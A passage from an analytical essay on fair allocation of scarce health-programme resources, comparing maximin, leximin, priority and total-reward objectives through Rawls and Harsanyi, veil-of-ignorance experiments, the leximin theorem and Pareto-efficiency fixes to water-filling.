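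The ex-post figure is never higher than the ex-ante one. However events turn out, the lowest outcome is no higher than any group's outcome, so its expected value is no higher than any group's expected outcome, including the lowest expected outcome.

One of their demand patterns shows how the two objectives can differ. An agency has one unit of supplies, and two states may ask for help in turn. Three cases are equally likely: neither state asks, only the first asks for one unit, or both ask for one unit each. A state that asks for nothing counts as fully served. When the first request arrives, the agency does not know whether another will follow. It gives x to the first state and keeps the rest.

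| x | Expected fill rate, first state | Expected fill rate, second state | Ex-ante minimum | Ex-post minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2/3 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The ex-post minimum is the same in all three rows, so the agency can't use it to choose between them. But if x is 1, the second state is never better served than the first and gets nothing when both ask, whereas if x is 2/3, either state may end up worse served, depending on how many requests arrive. When the ex-post minimum is unchanged, Manshadi and colleagues prefer a higher ex-ante minimum because it reduces systematic bias against one recipient.

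Their main focus is still ex-post fairness. Pandemics and natural disasters are rare, so recipients see only one realised outcome, and a policy that is fair in expectation can be unfair every time. For example, a lottery for a single treatment gives two patients equal chances, but one of them always gets nothing.

Pardeshi and colleagues use expected outcomes because their model has fewer resources than people in most rounds, and anyone who misses out has a realised utility of zero. In those rounds, the lowest realised utility and the product of realised utilities are both zero under every policy, so neither measure distinguishes good policies from bad ones. Expected utilities can, because they depend on each person's chance of getting a resource. For example, if two people compete for one resource worth 10 to one and 5 to the other, a maximin planner gives them chances of one third and two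 thirds respectively, so each has an expected utility of 3.33.

Their other reason is that if the planner keeps repeating the same lottery, each person's average utility over time approaches its expected value. *Forward-backward Contention Resolution Schemes for Fair Rationing* (2025) makes a similar point about distributors who supply the same vendors every week. The usual fill rate, the fraction of a vendor's demand that the distributor meets over the whole period, is close to expected deliveries divided by expected demand.

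Neither reason fully applies to the diabetes programme. Patients have healthy months even without a monitor, so a group's realised total is unlikely to be zero. The long-run argument assumes that the same people face the same prospects in every round, but dropout is permanent, so later rounds cannot make up for bad luck early on.

En and colleagues compare expected outcomes because equalising realised outcomes would waste too much. In their main example, two refugees with nearly identical profiles arrive when one place is available in a city with good job prospects and another in a remote area. The planner can give both the same chance of the city place, but equalising their realised outcomes would require leaving it empty.

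Guaranteeing realised outcomes also becomes harder as the number of recipients grows. Manshadi and colleagues compare each policy with the minimum fill rate possible if demand were certain. With n recipients and expected demand well above supply, no policy can guarantee an ex-post minimum of more than (n + 1)/(2n) of that rate under every pattern of demand. This limit is 75% for two recipients and close to 50% for many. The best possible ex-ante guarantee does not depend on n.

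The choice matters less when groups are large and their members' outcomes are independent, because good and bad luck largely cancel out within each group. In a group 100 times as large, the random variation in the average is about a tenth as great. A larger group does little to reduce the effect of a shock that hits all members at once, such as a breakdown of the app the patients use.

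## Arguments for putting the worst-off group first

Supporters of maximin argue that people would choose to put the worst-off group first if they did not know which group they belonged to, that this priority follows from simple conditions on a fair ranking, and that a health programme has a duty not to widen existing gaps.

### Choosing without knowing one's place

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), denies that a larger total for many people can justify sacrifices by a few. He asks what rules people would agree on for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows his or her own class, wealth or talents. His argument for maximin runs roughly as follows:

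1. Principles of justice are fair if free and rational people would agree on them behind the veil.
2. Behind the veil, nobody has any evidence about how likely they are to end up in a particular position.
3. Some positions could be intolerable. People need "primary goods", such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, for almost any plan of life, and gains beyond a secure supply matter much less to them.
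4. People who have no probabilities to go on and a great deal to lose should choose the rules under which the worst position is as good as possible.

Rawls concludes that they would accept the difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged.

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), Harsanyi accepts the veil of ignorance, having used a version of it himself in the 1950s, but rejects the maximin rule. He imagines someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. A person who judges each option by its worst outcome must stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however good the other job is. Harsanyi considers it irrational to let such an unlikely event settle the decision.

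In Harsanyi's version of the veil, the chooser has an equal chance, 1/n, of being each of the n members of society. A rational chooser then maximises expected utility, which is

(1/n) × (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_n)

or average utility. In the invented diabetes programme, a person with an equal chance of being any of the 30 patients can expect 6.3 healthy months a year if the quick responders get all three monitors. The maximin split offers 5.3. If utility is simply the number of healthy months, this person prefers to send every monitor to the quick responders.

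The result can change if early months matter more than later ones. Suppose the utility of m healthy months is −1/m, and every patient gets their group's average. The equal-chance chooser now prefers the maximin split, in which the three groups average 5, 5 and 6 months. But the chooser would still accept a slightly lower minimum for a large gain elsewhere. If another split offered 11 months to the quick responders, 4.9 to the slow ones and 6 to the self-managers, the chooser would prefer it, but a maximin planner would reject it.

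Rawls objects that utilities of this kind measure people's taste for gambling, which he says has no moral significance. Harsanyi replies that they measure how much people care about different outcomes. On his view, someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 badly wants the $1,000 and hardly minds losing the $5.

Rawls and Harsanyi also disagree about whether people behind the veil may use probabilities. Rawls accepts that equal probabilities would be reasonable if the choosers had to use some, but he thinks probabilities must be based on evidence. Harsanyi answers that nobody can avoid using them. For example, someone who chooses between getting $100 if a candidate wins an election and getting $100 if the candidate loses reveals whether they think the chance of winning is above or below one half. By the same reasoning, people who follow maximin act as though they were almost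 certain to be the worst-off person in society. Harsanyi adds that equal probabilities express the moral idea of giving everyone's interests the same weight.

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, separates maximin as a standard of fairness from maximin as a rule for decisions under uncertainty, and offers reasons for the standard that do not depend on the rule. One of them, which he calls the strains of commitment, is that people should agree only to principles they could honestly live by whatever position they turn out to have. Under the total-reward objective, slow responders would have to accept getting no monitors because monitors help other patients more. Harsanyi thinks the better-off could complain too, for instance if an agreement denied them a life-saving drug to give someone worse off a small benefit.

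Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about moral ideals more than about decision theory. Rawls leaves out probabilities to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi uses equal chances to model an impersonal point of view. If so, the veil of ignorance cannot settle whether to favour the worst-off or the average, because the answer depends on how the choice behind the veil is described.

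### Harsanyi's counterexamples

Harsanyi also tests the difference principle on particular cases. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. Patient A is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with the drug. Patient B has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with it. Harsanyi says that the difference principle requires giving the drug to B, the less fortunate patient, although it would do far more good for A.

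Harsanyi's case is a weaker objection to maximin reward, which compares outcomes after treatment. If the untreated patient dies at once, the worst outcome is the same whichever patient the doctor treats. Maximin then ranks the two choices equally, and leximin favours treating A because a full recovery is better than a few extra months. Harsanyi's verdict requires a measure on which B's cancer makes B worse off than A would be even if A died of pneumonia.

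Another of his cases does apply to maximin reward. In it, an extremely expensive treatment would very slightly improve the condition of one person with a severe intellectual disability, but paying for it would deprive some of the most gifted students of all higher education. A maximin planner must pay for the treatment however many students lose higher education, as long as none of them becomes worse off than the person treated.

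Rawls defends such results with Kant's principle that nobody should treat another person merely as a means. Harsanyi replies that refusing people a resource they never owned does not use them as a means. If it did, he adds, giving absolute priority to a trivial need would wrong the people whose important needs went unmet. He concedes that the two theories would agree in most everyday situations, but says they have to be compared on the cases where they differ.

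### What people choose behind a veil

Rawls and Harsanyi both predict how people would choose, and *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) tests this experimentally. The groups in the study usually reached agreement, but overwhelmingly preferred to maximise average income subject to a guaranteed floor. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) describes the full design and adds later experiments at universities in Canada, the United States and Poland.

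Each group had five students. They read about four principles, passed a test on them, and practised on tables of incomes for five income classes. In one table, the option with the highest minimum income paid $15,000 a year to the lowest class and $21,000 to the highest. Another paid these classes $12,000 and $32,000. The students then discussed the principles and voted by secret ballot. Most versions of the experiment required a unanimous decision. The experimenters used the chosen principle to select a table of payments and assigned each student to an income class at random.

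| Principle chosen | Groups |
|---|---|
| Highest average income with a guaranteed floor | 63 |
| Highest average income | 10 |
| Highest average income with a limit on the gap between rich and poor | 7 |
| Highest floor | 1 |
| No agreement | 7 |

All seven groups without an agreement were in Poland, where the organisers cut off discussion after five minutes.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer also tried to draw students' attention to the risk of a bad result. In some sessions they lowered the worst incomes and raised the best ones in the practice tables. In others they credited each student with $40 and described the payments as losses from that sum. None of the 30 groups in these sessions chose the highest floor, and 21 chose a guaranteed floor. The results changed little when they removed every mention of justice. Four of six groups chose a guaranteed floor, and the other two chose the highest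 average.

The students' discussions help explain the choice. Many wanted to make sure nobody went hungry, but also to reward effort and leave people free to earn more. The typical floor at the three North American universities was a little over $10,000 a year, close to the poverty line the experimenters had in mind. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher Richard Hare, who compared such a floor to fire insurance. People insure their houses because losing one would be a calamity, but they do not spend everything they have to make the worst case slightly better.

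The experiments do not reproduce Rawls's conditions, since the students knew who they were and could lose only a little money. Teng, Wang and Yang, in *Justice, What Money Can Buy*, tried to make a low position worse for participants. Each participant chose how to divide money between two people before learning which one they would be. The most unequal division gave one person 240 units and the other 0. Each step towards equality took 20 from the first and gave 10 to the second, until both had 80.

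Both people then did a computer task, earning 30 units for every slider they moved exactly to the middle of a line. In one version, only people who had received at least 75 units could see a numerical scale that made the task much easier. The equal division was the only one that let both people see the scale, and a majority of participants chose it. In an earlier experiment by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch with the same divisions but no second task, only 13.7% followed the difference principle.

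The result supports Rawls's point that people protect the minimum when falling below it would mean losing something they need later. But it does not favour Rawls over Harsanyi. The equal division lowers the expected first payment from 120 to 80 but guarantees the scale, which a person would otherwise have only half the time. Teng and colleagues calculate that someone who cares only about expected earnings should choose the equal division if the scale helps them complete at least three more sliders.

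Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, ran five online studies in which 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees on fields ranging from sparse to dense. The other three players were computer programs, although most participants believed they were people. The assistant could help either the players on the worst fields or those on the best fields, which would yield the most trees overall. Some participants chose before they knew their own field, and a control group chose after learning theirs.

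In four of the five studies, participants behind the veil were more likely than the control group to choose the principle of helping the worst-off. In the two largest studies, with about 890 people each, their odds of choosing it were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high as the control group's. If half of a control group chose this principle, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that about 72% chose it behind the veil. In the last study, Weidinger and colleagues replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "A" and "B", showed only charts of the results, and found no significant effect.

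They then assigned participants to a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off but now stood to gain by switching, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% in the control group. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest but now stood to gain from help for the worst-off, the corresponding figures were 29% and 33%.

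Rawls and Harsanyi both describe choosers who look after their own interests, but many participants had other reasons. In the first study, mentions of fairness in participants' explanations accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. Participants gave these explanations after choosing and seeing the results, so some may have been justifying choices they had made for other reasons. The veil also had an effect in the study where participants knew the other players were programs, which nobody could treat unfairly.

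Weidinger and colleagues offered participants only two principles, and neither was the guaranteed floor that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups preferred. The Weidinger results therefore show that many people would rather help the worst-off than maximise the total, but not that they would give the worst-off the absolute priority that maximin requires.

### Hammond equity and the leximin theorem

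A different defence of maximin avoids hypothetical choices and starts from conditions on how a planner should rank outcomes. Write an outcome as a list of group values, such as (110, 20, 60) for the diabetes programme when the quick responders get every monitor. Consider three conditions on a ranking of such lists:

- *Strong Pareto.* If no group is worse off in u than in v and at least one is better off, u ranks above v.
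- *Anonymity.* Swapping values between groups makes no difference to the ranking.
- *Hammond equity.* If u and v differ only in the values of groups i and j, and v_i < u_i < u_j < v_j, then u ranks at least as high as v.

A complete and transitive ranking of all lists of n numbers meets the three conditions if and only if it is leximin. A ranking is complete if it compares every pair of lists, and transitive if, whenever u ranks at least as high as v and v at least as high as w, u ranks at least as high as w. *Equity, Arrow's Conditions, and Rawls' Difference Principle* (Peter Hammond, 1976) and *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, 1977) established this theorem. Both papers started from rules that turn people's utilities into a social ranking, and used further conditions to ensure that only the lists of utilities matter.

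Leximin meets the conditions, as is easy to check. To show that only leximin does, we sort two lists from lowest to highest and find the first place k where they differ, with u_k > v_k. Wherever a later entry of v is higher than the matching entry of u, we lower it to u's level and raise v_k by a tiny amount, keeping it below u_k. By Hammond equity, each of these changes leaves v at least as good as before. Afterwards, no entry of v is higher than the matching entry of u, and entry k is still lower. By strong Pareto, u is then better than the altered v, and so better than the original.

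The proof also shows how strong an assumption Hammond equity is. A tiny gain for one group can justify an enormous loss for another, and a planner can repeat the step for any number of groups. Starting from (1, 100, 100), a planner can move to (1.1, 2, 100) and then to (1.2, 2, 2). Both moves are justified under Hammond equity, although the lowest group gains only 0.2 in total and the other two lose 98 each. In the diabetes programme, (22, 21, 60) would rank above (110, 20, 60), even though the quick responders lose 88 healthy months and the slow ones gain only one.

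Anyone who thinks the size of gains and losses matters will therefore reject Hammond equity. They can still accept the weaker Pigou–Dalton principle, under which a transfer from a better-off group to a worse-off one is an improvement if the worse-off group gains exactly what the other loses and does not overtake it. This principle gives some priority to the worse-off without committing the planner to maximin. A defender of Hammond equity can reply that the better-off group remains better off even after its loss, so the other group's claim is still more urgent. But that reply assumes that urgency depends only on how well off the groups are, not on how much they stand to gain or lose.

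D'Aspremont and Gevers also derive leximin, but without assuming Hammond equity. They keep strong Pareto and anonymity and add the condition that groups with the same value in both lists do not affect the ranking. They also assume that a planner can tell which group is better off but cannot compare the sizes of gains. Formally, applying the same increasing function to every value must leave the ranking unchanged. Only leximin and its opposite, which gives absolute priority to the best-off group, satisfy these conditions. Adding a very mild concern for equality rules out the opposite.

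That argument does not suit maximin reward well. Group values are expected sums of rewards, so a planner who uses them already treats the sizes of gains as meaningful. A planner willing to trade healthy months between two patients in the same group needs a special reason to say that months in different groups can't be compared.

### Need and existing gaps

Killian and colleagues argue from health equity that decisions in areas such as public health must both improve outcomes and prevent disparities between groups. One reason to accept this is that differences in health often reflect income, surroundings or past care, which patients did not choose. A programme that favours the people who respond best can widen these differences, and its planners are responsible for the gaps they create. They should therefore direct help towards those who would otherwise fall behind.

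In the diabetes example, the quick and slow responders are equally healthy without monitors, but maximizing total reward creates a 90-month gap between them.

However, a duty not to widen gaps does not require maximin. Giving each group one monitor also satisfies this duty here, since the gap between the highest and lowest groups falls from 40 months to 25. Following maximin can even violate the duty. Suppose two groups both start at 20, and a planner can either bring both to 25 or bring one to 26 and the other to 60. Maximin selects the unequal result because its lowest value is one point higher.

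Need is also ambiguous. It can mean that a group is badly off or that help would benefit it. Maximin reward follows the first meaning, while health economists often use the second, defining need as the capacity to benefit.

### Equality, priority and having enough

Moral philosophers distinguish several reasons for caring about the worse-off, and these can lead to different decisions. Suppose a planner has to choose one of four outcomes for two groups of equal size, with these average healthy months a year:

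| Outcome | Group 1 | Group 2 | Objective that favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 3 | Smallest gap |
| Q | 4 | 6 | Maximin |
| R | 3.5 | 10 | Priority, with square-root weights |
| S | 2 | 12 | Highest total |

An egalitarian cares about how groups compare with one another. Someone who cared about nothing else would choose P, although both groups are better off in Q. In his lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1991), Derek Parfit calls this the levelling down objection: equality seems to count in favour of a change that harms some people and benefits nobody. Many egalitarians answer that equality is only one value among several, so they can say that P is better in one respect but worse overall.

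Maximin never favours levelling down, which means lowering one group merely to close a gap. If every group does at least as well in one outcome as in another, the lowest value in the first is at least as high as the lowest value in the second. A maximin planner may be indifferent to a group's loss if the lowest value stays the same, but leximin ranks the outcome with the loss as worse. The Gini index, in contrast, is zero in P and 0.1 in Q, so it should not be a planner's only measure of success.

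Parfit's own alternative is the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how anyone else is doing. He compares this to people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe whether or not anyone lives lower down. One way to express the view is to maximise the sum of the square roots of the group averages. An extra month then counts for less as a group becomes better off, but it always counts for something. R has the highest sum, about 5.03, compared with 4.45 for Q. Group 2's four extra months outweigh the half month that group 1 loses.

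A maximin planner who moves from R to Q must give that half month more weight than the four months. This weighting is much harder to defend than the claim that a month matters more to someone who is worse off. The health equity argument supports the weaker claim, so it fits the priority view at least as well as it fits maximin.

Harry Frankfurt (1987), in *Equality as a Moral Ideal*, argues that what matters is whether everyone has enough. If three healthy months were enough, P, Q and R would all be acceptable, and a planner who wanted the highest total among them would choose R. The guaranteed floor in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments is the same kind of rule.

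Someone must decide where to set a threshold, and a planner who counts how many groups reach it may neglect those furthest below to lift others just over it. Maximin needs no threshold and would never make that trade, but it still puts the lowest group first when every group is doing well.

### From a society to a single programme

Rawls wrote the difference principle for the main institutions of a society. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that it applies alongside equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and that scholars disagree about which institutions these principles cover. Some include only institutions that can use legal force, while others include any that affect people's lives deeply enough. A private health app would fall outside the first account but might fall within the second if enough people depended on it.

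In his 1974 article, Rawls says he did not intend the maximin criterion for small-scale questions such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi found this restriction implausible because he did not see why a basic moral principle should depend on the number of people involved. Rawls can reply that the rules of a whole society shape people's entire lives, and that people cannot opt out of those rules as they can leave a programme.

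*COVID-19 double jeopardy* recommends reasoning behind a veil of ignorance when medical resources are scarce and groups start from unequal positions. Patients in a programme could ask which allocation they would accept if they did not know their own group, but they would not face the conditions that Rawls's case for maximin depends on. The planner knows how many patients are in each group and has estimates of how they respond, so the chances can be estimated. The stakes also vary. A year of slightly higher blood sugar is a smaller loss than a life without basic liberties or opportunities. The case for protecting the worst-off group is stronger where missing out could mean death or lasting disability.

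Another difficulty is that Rawls identifies the least advantaged by their prospects over a whole life, whereas a programme records only a few outcomes over a limited period. The patients with the highest blood sugar may be wealthy and otherwise secure, while some with good readings may be poor and have several other illnesses. A planner who prioritises the group that does worst on this one measure could direct help away from people who are worse off overall.

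## Pareto efficiency when utilities rise with budget

Killian and colleagues also give a reason for maximin reward that does not depend on any view about who deserves help. They write that its solutions are Pareto optimal "given monotonicity conditions on the utility functions", meaning that no change to the split can benefit one group without harming another. This is true if values are *strictly increasing*, so that extra budget always raises a group's value. It can fail if values are only *weakly increasing*, so that extra budget never lowers a group's value but may leave it unchanged.

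### Weak and strong efficiency

A split is *Pareto efficient*, or strongly efficient, if no other feasible split makes at least one group better off and none worse off. It is *weakly efficient* if no other feasible split makes every group better off. Every maximin split is weakly efficient, because a split that made every group better off would have a higher minimum utility. A maximin split may not be strongly efficient.

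Suppose group 1 has value 1 whatever its budget, group 2 has value 2 + b_2, and the planner has 5 units to divide. The possible values run from (1, 2), if group 1 gets everything, to (1, 7), if group 2 does. The lowest value is always 1, so every split is a maximin solution, but only (1, 7) is strongly efficient. Water-filling gives each unit to the group with the lowest value. That is always group 1, so it receives all 5 units and the result is (1, 2).

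Radunović and Le Boudec call this the main problem with maximin as a social objective and point out that leximin avoids it. Here leximin selects (1, 7), which has the highest second-lowest value.

Leximin never wastes budget in this way. Suppose another split made one group better off than the leximin split does, and no group worse off. If we list each split's values from lowest to highest, every entry in the other split's list is at least as high as the matching entry in the leximin list, and at least one is higher. The other split's list is therefore higher at the first place where the two differ, which contradicts the assumption that the original split was leximin. *Envy-freeness up to one item* (2020) credits this observation to Plaut and Roughgarden.

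### When every unit of budget helps

Maximin and leximin coincide if the planner can divide the budget in any proportion and every V_g is continuous and strictly increasing. As in the proof for water-filling, let r* be the highest minimum that any split can reach, and let m_g be the smallest share that brings group g to at least r*. Every maximin split gives each group at least m_g. If the m_g added up to less than B, the planner could give every group its m_g plus an equal part of the remainder. This would raise every group above r*, contradicting the definition of r*.

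The m_g therefore add up to B, and the only maximin split gives each group m_g. A leximin split has the highest possible minimum, so it must be the same split, and it is efficient. Groups that receive any budget end at r*, and groups that start above r* receive nothing. For example, if the values are 2 + b_1 and 4 + 2b_2 and there are 4 units to divide, both groups end at 5.33.

But under the same conditions, every other split that spends the whole budget is efficient too. If switching from such a split to another leaves no group worse off, each group's share must be at least as large as before, because values are strictly increasing. The original shares already add up to B, so none of them can have grown, and the two splits are the same. This argument also works if the planner can assign only whole units.

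In the same example, giving everything to group 1 yields (6, 4), equal shares yield (4, 8), and giving everything to group 2 yields (2, 12). All three splits are efficient, as is the maximin split. Efficiency is a reason not to leave budget unspent, for instance by withholding help to close a gap between groups, but it is no reason to prefer maximin to maximizing total reward or to favouring an arbitrary group.

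Rawls makes the same point about dividing a fixed stock of goods between two people. Every division that wastes nothing is efficient, including those in which one person has everything. Even serfdom can be efficient if every reform would make landowners worse off. He concludes that choosing among efficient arrangements requires a principle of justice, and he generally prefers a just arrangement to an efficient but unjust one.

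### Budgets that change from round to round

The argument that every full split is efficient requires each group's budget to be a single number. Killian and colleagues instead define it as a list with one entry per round, so two groups can both gain by trading budget in early rounds for budget in late ones.

Suppose a programme has one nurse for two months and can divide her time between two groups. Patients in group 1 are likely to drop out soon, so a full month of her time is worth 2 points to them this month and 1 point next month. Patients in group 2 will change medication next month, so her time is worth 1 point to them this month and 2 points next month. Both groups start at 1 point, and part of a month is worth proportionally less.

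| First month | Second month | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 2 | Group 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Half each | Half each | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Group 1 | Group 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Group 1 | Group 1 | 4 | 1 |

All four schedules use the nurse's full time, and either group would benefit from more of her time in either month. But the schedule that gives (2, 2) is not even weakly efficient, because both groups do better at (3, 3). The half-and-half schedule is the best that maximin can achieve with fixed shares, and it also falls short of (3, 3). Water-filling searches only fixed shares, so its solution is at best efficient among those.

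Maximin is always efficient if the planner can search all schedules, budgets are divisible, and values are continuous and strictly increasing in every round's budget. Suppose another schedule made one group better off and none worse off. The planner could then take a small enough amount of budget from the group that gained and share it among the others, leaving every group above the old minimum. But maximin had already made that minimum as high as possible, so no such schedule exists. Efficiency now excludes some full schedules, but it doesn't single out maximin, since (4, 1) is also efficient.

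A schedule that responds to patients' states can do better still. Suppose two groups have one patient each, and the nurse can make one visit a day. Each patient has a flare-up on 10% of days, independently of the other, and a visit is worth one point on a flare-up day and nothing on other days. If the nurse visits the patients on alternate days, each gains 0.05 points a day on average. If she visits whoever has a flare-up and tosses a coin when both do, each gains 0.095. A split can therefore be efficient among all splits fixed in advance and still give both groups only about half of what they would gain from a responsive schedule.

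### What the proof of monotonicity establishes

Killian and colleagues argue that group values rise with the budget because a larger budget gives the planner more policies to choose from. The best policy in the larger set is at least as good as the best in the smaller one, but not necessarily better, so this shows only that group values are weakly increasing. Their proof for the upper bound L_g has the same limitation, because the slope of L_g is a sum of prices that cannot be negative but can be zero.

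Flat stretches are common in practice. The value is flat throughout for the self-managers in the diabetes example and for the two unresponsive groups in the simulated test case. Even a very responsive group stops gaining once the budget covers all its members. Group C in that test case has 5 arms, so its value is flat from 5 actions per round up to the full budget of 20.

Budget ranges over which a group's value stays flat harm Pareto efficiency only where they leave the planner with budget to waste. When the budget is divisible and values are continuous and weakly increasing, this can be stated as an exact condition. The condition uses the remainder R = B − Σ m_g, where m_g is the share of the budget B that group g needs to reach r*.

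- If R is zero, the maximin split is unique and efficient, as in the strict case.
- If R is positive, every maximin split is efficient if and only if no group could gain from R, even by receiving all of it.

When R is positive, some groups must be stuck at r*, and their flat stretches must together be long enough to absorb all of R. Otherwise the planner could use R to raise the minimum. A planner who looks only at the minimum may therefore spend all of R on groups that gain nothing, which is inefficient if any group could have gained from it. If no group could gain from R, every maximin split has the same values and no split improves on them.

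In the example with values 1 and 2 + b_2, no group needs any budget to reach r* = 1. All 5 units are left over, and group 2 could use all of them. If the groups in the diabetes case could share monitors, three a month would bring the quick and slow responders to 50 healthy months with nothing left over, and four would bring them level with the self-managers at 60. Maximin doesn't determine who gets any monitors beyond the fourth, so a planner could give them all to the self-managers.

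Rawls encountered the same problem. He says the difference principle is compatible with efficiency, because once it is fully satisfied nobody can gain unless the least advantaged lose. To keep the principle simple, he assumes that people's prospects are "close-knit", meaning that nobody's prospects can change without changing everyone else's, so there are no flat stretches. For cases where this assumption fails, he states a "lexical difference principle", which is leximin. *Close-knitness* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, explains that under the revised idea of mutual benefit, as some people's situations improve, the others' should improve too, or at least not get worse. The move from (1, 2) to (1, 7) meets that standard.

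Rawls doubted that anyone would need the lexical version, because he thought that if the better-off stood to gain a great deal, there would surely be some way to help the worse-off too. That is plausible for a society, which can tax the gains and spend the money on other things. But a programme that can give only monitors cannot compensate people whom monitors don't help, so leximin matters more here than Rawls expected it to in a society.

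### Whole units and ties

If the planner has to assign whole units, more than one split can be maximin even when values strictly increase with budget. Suppose one unit would raise group 1 from 1 to 1.1 or group 2 from 1 to 5. The two outcomes, (1.1, 1) and (1, 5), are both efficient and have a minimum of 1, but leximin selects (1, 5). Water-filling starts with a tie, and Killian and colleagues do not specify how to break it. A program that takes the first group on the list would produce (1.1, 1).

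If values are strictly increasing, water-filling agrees with leximin under a tie-breaking rule that gives each unit to whichever of the lowest groups it would raise to the highest value. Ties below r* do not affect the result, because every group receives at least m_g regardless. Once every group has reached r*, suppose k groups are exactly at r*. Fewer than k units can remain, since k units would raise the minimum above r*. Each remaining unit raises a different one of these groups, and the rule makes the raised values as high as possible.

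Leximin cannot break every tie. If one unit would raise either of two identical groups from 1 to 3, then (3, 1) and (1, 3) are equally good. Radunović and Le Boudec use these two points to illustrate a set with no fair allocation in the network engineers' sense, which requires that one flow can gain only at the expense of another that was no better off. They describe a general algorithm that maximises the minimum, fixes whatever cannot rise further and repeats. On their example, it stops at (1, 1), which is not Pareto optimal. They regard such sets as artificial and know of no real network that has one. But a health programme faces this choice when it has one visit to give and two similar groups.

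A lottery removes the tie because it makes the budget divisible in expectation. With a fair coin, each of the two identical groups has an expected utility of 2. The result is less attractive when one unit would raise group 1 to 1.1 or group 2 to 5. The best maximin lottery then gives the unit to group 1 about 98% of the time, and both groups have an expected utility of about 1.1.

### Repairing water-filling

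The planner can avoid waste by no longer funding a group that the remaining budget cannot raise. The repaired procedure treats every group as open at the start:

1. Find the open group with the lowest value.
2. Find the smallest number of extra units that would raise its value.
3. If the remaining budget covers that number, give the group those units. Otherwise, close the group.
4. Repeat until every group is closed.

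When group 1's value is 1 and group 2's is 2 + b_2, the planner closes group 1 immediately and gives all 5 units to group 2, which yields (1, 7). In the diabetes case with six monitors, the sixth now goes to the slow responders instead of the self-managers.

The resulting split is efficient for any weakly increasing values. Each group ends with the smallest share that achieves its value, so any split that leaves no group worse off must give every group at least that share. Only the leftover budget could then make a group better off, but the planner closed each group because adding all the remaining budget would not raise its value. The repair also does not lower the minimum. A group below r* never receives more than its m_g, so enough budget always remains to bring every group up to r*.

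Step 2 specifies the smallest number of units because a group's true value can stay flat for a while and then rise. Suppose a clinic's patients recover only if two nurses visit, so its value is 1, 1 and 3 with zero, one and two nurses. A planner who stopped considering the clinic because the first nurse added nothing would never reach 3. The upper bound L_g is concave, so once one unit adds nothing, no later unit will. A planner who uses L_g therefore has to check only the next unit, which takes at most one extra calculation per group. In Killian and colleagues' diabetes simulation, this would mean at most 87 calculations instead of 81.

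The repair can also correct a mistake caused by the bounds. In the earlier example with Ann, Ben and Cara, water-filling on the bounds wasted one of the two daily visits on a group that visits cannot help. The repaired procedure closes that group and gives both visits to Ann, Ben and Cara's group, raising its true value from 1 to 3. But the procedure guarantees efficiency only for the values that the planner feeds into it.

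Other allocation methods have such a cap built in. *Sequential Fair Allocation of Limited Resources under Stochastic Demands* (2020) considers people who gain nothing from receiving more than they demand. Its method gives each person a common amount or their full demand, whichever is smaller. If three people need 2, 4 and 10 units and the planner has 12, the common amount is 6, and they receive 2, 4 and 6. Equal shares of 4 would waste 2 units on the first person. The method is not maximin reward, because it equalises amounts rather than outcomes. It is still Pareto efficient, because it spends the whole budget unless it has met every demand.

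A planner who estimates values by simulation also needs a threshold for "no gain", since random error can make a flat group appear to improve slightly. The choice of threshold matters because the repair does not apply to a group that does improve, even slightly. If group 1 started at 1 and gained only 0.01 per unit, water-filling would give (1.05, 2). That outcome is efficient, and leximin would rank it above (1, 7).

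### Efficiency for groups and for patients

If the planner solves each group's problem exactly, an efficient split is also efficient among individual patients. If another way of using fixed shares helped one patient and harmed nobody, it would raise that patient's group total without lowering any other, so the split would not have been efficient. In practice, planners use Whittle indices, which can produce a suboptimal policy. It may then be possible to help one patient without harming any other, even if the split between groups is efficient.

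Efficiency between groups does not determine how a group's gains are shared among its members, and a change that benefits a group can harm some of them. Suppose Dan joins Ann, Ben and Cara. Each of the other three needs visits on two of the three days, and each completed course is worth 1 point. Dan needs a visit every day, and his course is worth 1.5. With one visit a day, the nurse does best to treat Dan, because she could otherwise complete only one of the other courses. With two visits a day, she does best to treat the other three, for a total of 3 points, because treating Dan and one other patient would yield only 2.5. The larger budget doubles the group's value from 1.5 to 3, but Dan is no longer treated.

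## The loss of efficiency when groups cannot be made equal

A split can be Pareto efficient and still produce a very low total. Killian and colleagues illustrate this with two groups whose values at budget b are V_1(b) = C(b + 1) and V_2(b) = ε(b + 1), where C is very large and ε is very small. No split brings the two values close together, so maximin gives the whole budget to the second group, which gains far less from it than the first would.

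### A worst-off group that barely responds

Suppose C is 100, ε is 0.01 and the budget is 10 units. Group 1 starts at 100 and group 2 starts at 0.01. All 10 units would raise group 2 only to 0.11, so it stays the worst-off group and water-filling gives it every unit.

| Objective | Units (group 1 / group 2) | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0 / 10 | 100 | 0.11 | 100.11 |
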